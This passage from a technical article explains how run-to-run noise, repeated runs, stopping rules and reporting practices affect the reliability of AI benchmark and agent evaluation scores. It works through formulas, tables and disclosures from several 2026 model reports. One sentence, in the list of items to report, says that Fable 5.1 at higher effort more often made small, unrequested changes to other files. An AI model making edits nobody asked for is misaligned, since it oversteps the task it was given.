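In this example, no number of runs could reliably show that a model with a two-point lead is better at such tasks in general. Repeated runs can detect smaller differences when the models are more alike, such as two versions of one model. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that the noise from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the noise between attempts, which makes repeating the evaluation very effective in such cases.

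### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

An evaluator who can run 500 attempts per model might choose between trying all 500 tasks once and trying 100 of them five times. Covering all the tasks is better both for claims about tasks in general and for estimating the score on the benchmark itself. For the model in the avg@k example, which solves 60% of 500 tasks on average, one attempt at every task gives a standard error of 1.0 point for its score on those 500 tasks. Five attempts at each of 100 randomly chosen tasks give a standard error of about 4.0 points, because the other 400 tasks are never tried.

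Choosing the better of two agents can take nearly the whole benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed results from public benchmarks to find how many tasks an evaluator needs to reach the same verdict as the full set. Huang allowed the partial run to leave up to a quarter of comparisons unresolved and to reach the wrong verdict at most 5% of the time in either direction. Under those limits, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, where agents operate apps, but 90% were needed on SWE-bench Verified. These figures don't account for noise between runs, because Huang treats the completed results as correct even though a second complete run could reverse a close result.

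One attempt per task can't show how much the results would change on a second attempt. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose using a small part of the budget to measure this. They had recorded answers to 880 programming problems, with five answers per problem from each of 16 model configurations. For each configuration, they tried to estimate the average score over all five answers from only 1,100 answers. Their method takes one answer to every problem and a second answer to 220 problems chosen at random. Compared with drawing 1,100 answers at random from the full record, it gave narrower confidence intervals for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

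On agents, the method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons. A version that skipped some programming problems to allow more repeats gave wider intervals than random sampling for all 16 configurations, typically by about 30%.

Once a comparison covers every task, any remaining budget can go to repeats. How many it needs depends on the number of tasks and on how often the models' success probabilities are near 50%. The squared run-to-run standard deviation is W/N, so the run-count formula becomes

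n = 2W(1.96 + 0.84)² / (N d²)

with d written as a fraction, such as 0.02 for two points. The table shows the runs per model needed to detect a two-point difference on a fixed set of tasks.

| | W = 0.02 (most tasks always or never solved) | W = 0.1 | W = 0.25 (every task solved half the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks | 27 | 131 | 327 |
| 100 tasks | 8 | 40 | 98 |
| 500 tasks | 2 | 8 | 20 |

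Within each column, the total number of attempts needed to detect a small difference is about the same for every benchmark size, so a smaller benchmark needs more runs. With W = 0.1, the total is roughly 3,900 attempts per model, which takes 8 runs on a 500-task benchmark and 131 runs on a 30-task benchmark.

An evaluator might try to save money by repeating only the borderline tasks. This works if an earlier, separate set of runs identifies them, but repeating tasks because they just failed biases the score upward. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, and the evaluator tries it again only after a failure and averages the two results. The expected result is then

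0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625

instead of 0.5.

### Choosing when to stop

Adding runs until a difference appears raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%, because each test along the way has its own 5% chance of one. The table shows this effect for two equally good models when the evaluator adds one run per model at a time and tests after each addition, with s known.

| Tests | Chance of declaring a difference at some point |
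|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

*Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments that compare two versions of a product, notes that if experimenters test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive approaches 100% when the experiment can continue indefinitely. The same error affects agent evaluations. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) examines tests for whether a skill (a package of instructions for an agent) improves results. When a standard test was repeated after every new result, up to 34.5% of useless skills were approved, compared with about 5% for a single test at a sample size chosen in advance.

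A more casual version is to rerun a model only when it loses. If two equally good models run once each, and the evaluator reruns the new one after a loss, the new model wins two times out of three.

The simplest remedy is to choose n in advance and test once, after all the runs are finished. An evaluator who wants to test earlier as well can plan the number of looks in advance and use a stricter cut-off at each one. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% with equally spaced looks, the cut-off rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.18 for two looks and 2.41 for five.

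Sequential tests let evaluators check the comparison after every result. In the study of agent skills, one such test kept false approvals at or below 2.2% in the same cases. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) develops a version for leaderboards that add one complete run of every model at a time. However, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that continuous monitoring on MMLU-Pro needs about 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test.

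Another approach is to stop when each model's score is precise enough, without looking at the gap between the models. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, suggest adding runs until a 95% prediction interval is narrow enough. This interval is the range that should contain the average of an equally large new set of runs:

mean ± t × s√(2/n)

Here t is the usual statistical multiplier, which is large for a few runs and falls toward 1.96 as the number of runs grows. On a benchmark of 5,760 short questions about directions, five of the six models reached a total width of one point in four runs or fewer. An agent with s = 1.5 would need about 70 runs, so that target is unrealistic for most agentic benchmarks.

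A precision rule also needs a minimum number of runs, because the first two runs may get exactly the same score by chance. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the evaluator would stop after two runs. On 500 tasks with s = 1.5, the chance of this is about 4%.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies a precision-based stopping rule to individual questions as well as whole benchmarks. In nine tests with about 200 questions and ten planned attempts at each, the rule cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% and changed the score by at most 2.2 points. Scores in the middle of the range needed the most attempts. None of the tests involved agents, and the target was an interval five points wide, which is too coarse for detecting a two-point difference. The rule's most useful feature for capability evaluations is a safeguard that requires more precision when the success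 rate is below 1%, so that the evaluation doesn't stop just before a rare success.

Whatever the rule, both models should run during the same period. In the study of agent skills, even the fixed-size test approved 65% of useless skills when baseline results were reused from an earlier version of the model, because the change in the model was counted as an effect of the skill.

### One task repeated 52 times

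When the benchmark is a single task, all the precision has to come from repeats. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. They paired three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times under fixed settings. (An agent here means the scaffold without its model.)

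They scored each finished program by AUC on a million flights the agents had never seen. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148, and the six pairings averaged between 0.7361 and 0.7456.

The best and worst of these averages differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 across identical runs of one pairing. When the researchers compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

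They used almost the same formula as Bjarnason and colleagues to estimate how many runs a reliable comparison would take. These estimates include a larger model, GLM-5.3, that they tested with the same three agents:

| Comparison | Difference in AUC | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 against the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best against worst agent on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
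| Best against worst agent on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The last two rows use the widest gap between agents on each model, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. Comparing agents with a smaller gap would take more runs.

The larger model was clearly better on average, with a gain of 7.1 standard errors. Yet if each model were run only once, the smaller model would still score higher 28% of the time.

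These figures come from one task, so they don't show how many runs a benchmark with hundreds of tasks needs. Fifty-two runs measured performance on the first year's flights precisely, but they couldn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to new flights. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original, and the gap between the best and worst pairing shrank from 0.0095 to 0.0021.

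Repeats are much more efficient for a team that only wants one good program. Three attempts were too few to rank the agents. But keeping the best of the three, after rejecting any that broke the task's rules, raised the median AUC by 0.0081, nearly as much as the larger model added.

### Weighing the cost

Repeated runs take a lot of compute. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours for 80 runs of two 32-billion-parameter models, or about 44 hours per run. At that rate, detecting a two-point difference with nine runs per model takes about 790 GPU hours, and detecting a one-point difference with 36 runs per model takes about 3,150. They accept that this is a real burden for academic groups, but argue that bad decisions based on noisy scores are a bigger one in the long run.

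That argument is convincing when a decision depends on a small difference and the runs are cheap. In the flight experiment, 113 runs of each of the two agents furthest apart on GLM-5.3 Flash would cost about $120 at list prices, not counting reasoning tokens. The 39 runs per agent on GLM-5.3 would cost about $750.

The case for nine runs is weaker for the most expensive benchmarks. Pilditch notes that a single task in some agentic benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. At $100 per task, running two models nine times each on 500 tasks would cost $900,000, which few decisions that depend on a two-point difference would justify.

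An evaluator who can't do enough runs to detect a small difference can settle for detecting larger ones. With three runs per model and s = 1.5, a two-point gap should count as unresolved. The evaluator can then choose between the models on price or speed instead of treating the higher score as proof that one is better.

One run per model is enough when the expected difference is much larger than the noise. With s = 1.5, one run each can reliably detect a difference of about six points, so it would almost certainly have revealed DeepSWE-preview's 11-point drop at temperature 0. But a single run per model gives no estimate of run-to-run noise, so the evaluator needs a value of s from earlier runs of a similar model in the same scaffold, or a paired test across many tasks.

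A single run can also show whether a score is above a threshold, if the score is far enough from it. If a model scores 70% with s = 1.5, further runs wouldn't change the conclusion that it is above 50% on those tasks. One run is also enough to check that a scaffold works before the real evaluation.

For the hardest tasks, even one success can be informative. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. The same applies to a dangerous capability, as long as the model couldn't have succeeded by guessing or by copying a known answer. A single failure is much less informative. A model that succeeds 10% of the time fails its first attempt 90% of the time, and it takes 29 failures in a row to rule out a success rate that high with 95% confidence.

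## Reporting a score and judging one that others report

An evaluator can choose how many runs to do, but most people see only the final score and depend on the published notes to judge it.

### What developers disclose

Most leading models come with a system card, the developer's report on how it tested the model. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, and Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. A note under the main results table gives the standard method for Mythos 5: max effort, default temperature and top-p, and an average over five trials. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has the same note for both versions. The November card for Mythos 5.2 includes findings by METR (2026), a research group that tests models before release.

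"Default" is vague, but it does little harm here. Anthropic's endpoint rejects other values for its recent models, so anyone who calls the same model gets practically the same settings. The word would be much less informative for an open model, because serving programs each have their own defaults.

The standard method has many exceptions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 at high effort instead of max. The September card averages scores over 16 attempts per problem for a set of physics problems, but over four for a set of research mathematics problems. A reader therefore has to check each benchmark's section as well as the note.

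OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has detailed footnotes on scaffolds and limits but gives no temperature, number of runs or spread. It reports each score as "the maximum at any effort". This is a fair way to show what the model can do, since users can also choose the effort level, but picking the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upward.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Astra scored 57.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If a model solves a task with probability q, and the variance of a single attempt, q(1 − q), averages 0.1 across tasks, one run of the benchmark has a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If two effort levels were equally good and OpenAI ran each once, reporting the higher score would add 2.2 points on average, slightly more than Astra's 2.1-point lead. Averaging several runs at each level would shrink this bias, but readers can't tell whether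 OpenAI did so.

Developers of open models sometimes disclose more, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-R1. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the OpenAI release, every evaluation of the open model GLM-5.3 ran in version 2.1.207 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The Jais Team's *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six open models for Arabic speakers, is the most thorough of the documents compared here:

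| Source | Settings | Runs or attempts per task | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 card | Default sampling, max effort unless noted | 5 unless noted | None in the main table |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | Default sampling, max effort unless noted | 5 unless noted, 10 to 15 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Standard errors on two Terminal-Bench versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Sampling not stated, best effort level | Not stated | None |
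| *Jais 3* | Developers' recommended sampling, greedy if there is none | 3 for each Jais 3 model | Standard deviations |
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | Not stated | Not stated | None |

### Checking a published error bar

Even a published standard error needs checking. In the September card, Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes from 15 attempts at each of the 66 tasks, or 990 in all. Treating all of them as independent gives

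√(0.558 × 0.442 / 990) ≈ 1.6 points

The same formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9% over 660 attempts. This matches the 1.6 to 2 points that Anthropic reports. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% over 700 attempts at 70 tasks, the formula also gives 1.9 points, but Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5.

Anthropic attributes the larger errors to the scientific tasks. A given model solves two-thirds of them either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. This explains the errors on Terminal-Bench-Science but not the small ones on Terminal-Bench 4.0. An error that accounted for the choice of tasks could be as low as 1.6 points there only if a model had almost exactly the same chance of solving each of its 66 tasks.

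Anthropic more likely treated the attempts as independent on one benchmark and allowed for the choice of tasks on the other. The standard error published for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is wrong both for a repeat on the same tasks and for tasks of this kind in general. If half of the variance lies between tasks, the correct values would be 1.1 points for the repeat and 4.5 points for tasks in general.

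When a developer doesn't report the spread, the formula still gives an upper limit on the noise from repeated, independent attempts at the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%, each averaged over five trials. The limit is about 0.4 points for each score and 0.6 for the gap between them. The half-point gap could therefore easily be due to chance, but it could also be real if the noise is well below the limit.

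### The Jais 3 repeat runs

The Jais 3 team ran each of its models, which range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, three times on each of its Arabic benchmarks, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs.

Small benchmarks were the noisiest. On a test with 100 questions about long documents, the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. On a test of Arab culture with 180 questions, it averaged 1.3 points. On ArabicMMLU, which originally had 14,455 exam questions, it was 0.2 points or less.

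Benchmark size accounts for most of this difference. On the 100-question test, a standard deviation of 3.1 points implies an average q(1 − q) of 100 × 0.031² ≈ 0.1. With the same average, a 14,455-question test would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, close to what the team found.

On 200 legal questions, the six models' standard deviations ranged from 0.15 to 1.61 points, but much of that variation could be chance, because each figure comes from only three runs.

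The repeated benchmarks are mostly question answering or translation, so their low variation may not carry over to agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents on 500 tasks and found that scores had standard deviations of up to 1.8 points, and many agentic benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks.

*Jais 3* also gives a clear rule for choosing each open model's settings in its comparisons. The team used the values from the developer's own benchmark tests if the technical report gave them, and otherwise those in the model card or its example code. If the developer recommended nothing, the team used greedy decoding. This fallback is the weakest part of the rule because greedy decoding can make a reasoning model loop, but the team published the settings for every model, so readers can see where the fallback applied.

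### What independent evaluators publish

Epoch AI lists the tools and token limits in its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, publishes the full prompt and keeps a dated log of changes. In February 2026 it upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the limits, and scores rose significantly. It then re-evaluated key models and removed the older results from its default graph. A reader can therefore tell whether two of its scores come from the same version of the test. But without the sampling settings or the number of runs, the reader can't judge whether a small gap between the scores is due to chance.

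SWE-bench's maintainers ran an experiment in which their own scaffold, mini-swe-agent, switched at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at every turn. The pair solved 39 of 50 tasks, compared with 33 for Sonnet 4 alone and 32 for GPT-5 alone. The maintainers warned that 50 tasks don't fully represent the benchmark and that these seemed slightly easier than average.

Noise between runs is another problem. If q(1 − q) averages 0.1, the gap between two runs of 50 tasks has a standard deviation of 3.2 tasks, so the lead of six over Sonnet 4 is only 1.9 standard errors. That lead was also the most striking result among five combinations. The maintainers then alternated between the two models on all 500 tasks and solved 333, again more than either model alone. This larger test is stronger evidence than the first, although they don't report repeating it.

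Terminal-Bench shows the number of attempts behind each score. On version 3.0, Fable 5 scored 33.8% over 265 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% over 272. The noise in each score is at most about 2.9 points, so the 0.6-point gap doesn't show which model is better. The site also marks attempts that ended in an error separately from ordinary failures.

### What to report

Each item below can change a score or its interpretation without any change to the model's name.

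- **Model version.** Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with added safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* gives scores on both halves of APEX-SWE, a coding benchmark. Success at diagnosing faults from system data fell from 69.7% to 50.3%, while the other half lost two points. The overall score therefore fell from about 65.5% to 54.8% under the same model name. Outside testers may also get an early version. METR made its observations on Mythos 5.2 in September, using a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

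- **Endpoint.** OpenAI ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, and warns that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. A gateway can also drop or change a setting along the way.

- **Settings sent and confirmed.** The report should give the temperature, top-p and any other cut-off, and state whether a test showed that they took effect. If the evaluator left them unset, the date of the run helps readers find out which defaults applied.

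- **Reasoning effort.** More effort can lower a score. Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, at medium effort. At higher levels it more often made small, unrequested changes to other files, which the grader counts as failures.

- **Scaffold, with its version and prompt.** According to noze, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, gives Astra's score as 63% with one scaffold and 99% with another. OpenAI's announcement lists the higher score and says in a footnote that its scaffold changes two settings. On FrontierCode, OpenAI also added instructions to avoid unrelated cleanup and follow the project's conventions.

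- **Limits on turns, tokens, time and memory.** GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a set of recent browser vulnerabilities with a limit of 300 turns. At similar settings but hitting fewer limits, it scored 11.5%.

- **Tasks included.** Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI left out 23 when it tested GPT-5. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by up to 3.2 points in theory, but Epoch AI calculated that it would change GPT-5 Mini's result on another leaderboard by only 0.1.

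- **Grader and its settings.** Fable 5.1 scored 62.1% on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, in Anthropic's table and 58.1% in OpenAI's. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader and adjusted the scores for length. Answer keys change too. The research firm Artificial Analysis corrected 16 reference answers in its 100-question AA-LCR benchmark, according to *Jais 3*. The description must also match the runs. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the Fable 5 card because it described a grading change that the published runs hadn't used.

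- **Number of runs, mean and standard deviation.** Readers need all three to calculate the error of a comparison. The name of the measure matters as well. Mercor reports that the re-released Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks on its APEX-Agents benchmark, which is 50.6%, but gives a pass@1 of 43.3%. The higher figure presumably counts tasks that the model solved at least once in several attempts.

- **Failed and refused attempts.** On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 20.9% of attempts, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished them. The published score was 84.3%. If Anthropic had counted the interrupted attempts as failures, the score would have been between 63.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many of them Opus 4.8 completed. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a user would get,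 including refusals and the substitute model.

All of this fits in a short note, such as this one for an invented model: "We tested Model X, version of October 1, 2026, through the vendor's own endpoint at high effort. We set temperature to 0.7 and top-p to 0.95 and confirmed both with test requests. We used scaffold version 2.1 with its standard prompt and allowed up to 250 turns and 2 million tokens per attempt. Unit tests graded each attempt. We ran all 500 tasks five times, and the mean score was 61.3% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. We counted twelve refusals and nine crashes as failures."

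### Auditing a comparison

Suppose a company announces that its model B beats model A on a 500-task benchmark, 64.5% to 62%. According to the notes, A's score comes from one run at temperature 0, while B's is the average of five runs (avg@5) at its recommended settings. The scaffold and everything else were the same. The notes don't include the spread across runs, so a reader might assume a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points for both models, based on similar agents.

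A's single run then has a standard error of 1.5 points, and B's average has one of 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67. The standard error of the gap is

√(1.5² + 0.67²) ≈ 1.64 points

The 2.5-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. If the two expected scores were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from B being 0.7 points behind to 5.7 points ahead.

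The different settings are a bigger problem. If A responds to temperature 0 as Devstral-2 did, its score at the recommended settings would be about the same. If it responds as DeepSWE-preview did, its score would be 11 to 15 points higher, well above B's. The reader should also check that reasoning was on for A, since some endpoints accept a temperature only when reasoning is off.

Four more runs of A at temperature 0 would reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.95 points. If the gap stayed at 2.5 points, it would be statistically significant, but it would still be between one model at temperature 0 and another at its recommended settings.

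The useful runs are of A at its own recommended settings. Seven of them, combined with B's existing five, would detect a true difference of 2.5 points about 80% of the time. The standard error of the new gap would be

1.5 × √(1/7 + 1/5) ≈ 0.88 points

Three possible results lead to different conclusions:

| A's average over seven new runs | B's lead | Lead in standard errors | Conclusion on these 500 tasks |
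|---|---|---|---|
| 61.5% | 3.0 points | 3.4 | B is better |
| 64.0% | 0.5 points | 0.6 | Unresolved, but B is unlikely to be more than about 2 points better |
| 67.0% | −2.5 points | −2.8 | A is better |

Comparing the new runs with A's original run also gives a rough estimate of how the settings affect A. The standard error of that difference would be 1.6 points, so the comparison would reliably detect an effect of about 4.5 points or more. Six more runs at temperature 0 would lower that threshold to about 2.2 points, but they are worth doing only if someone needs to know the effect of the settings. They aren't needed to decide which model is better at its recommended settings.

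B's old runs are usable only if its version, endpoint and scaffold haven't changed since. If the company can't confirm that, six new runs of each model during the same period would detect the same 2.5-point difference about as reliably.
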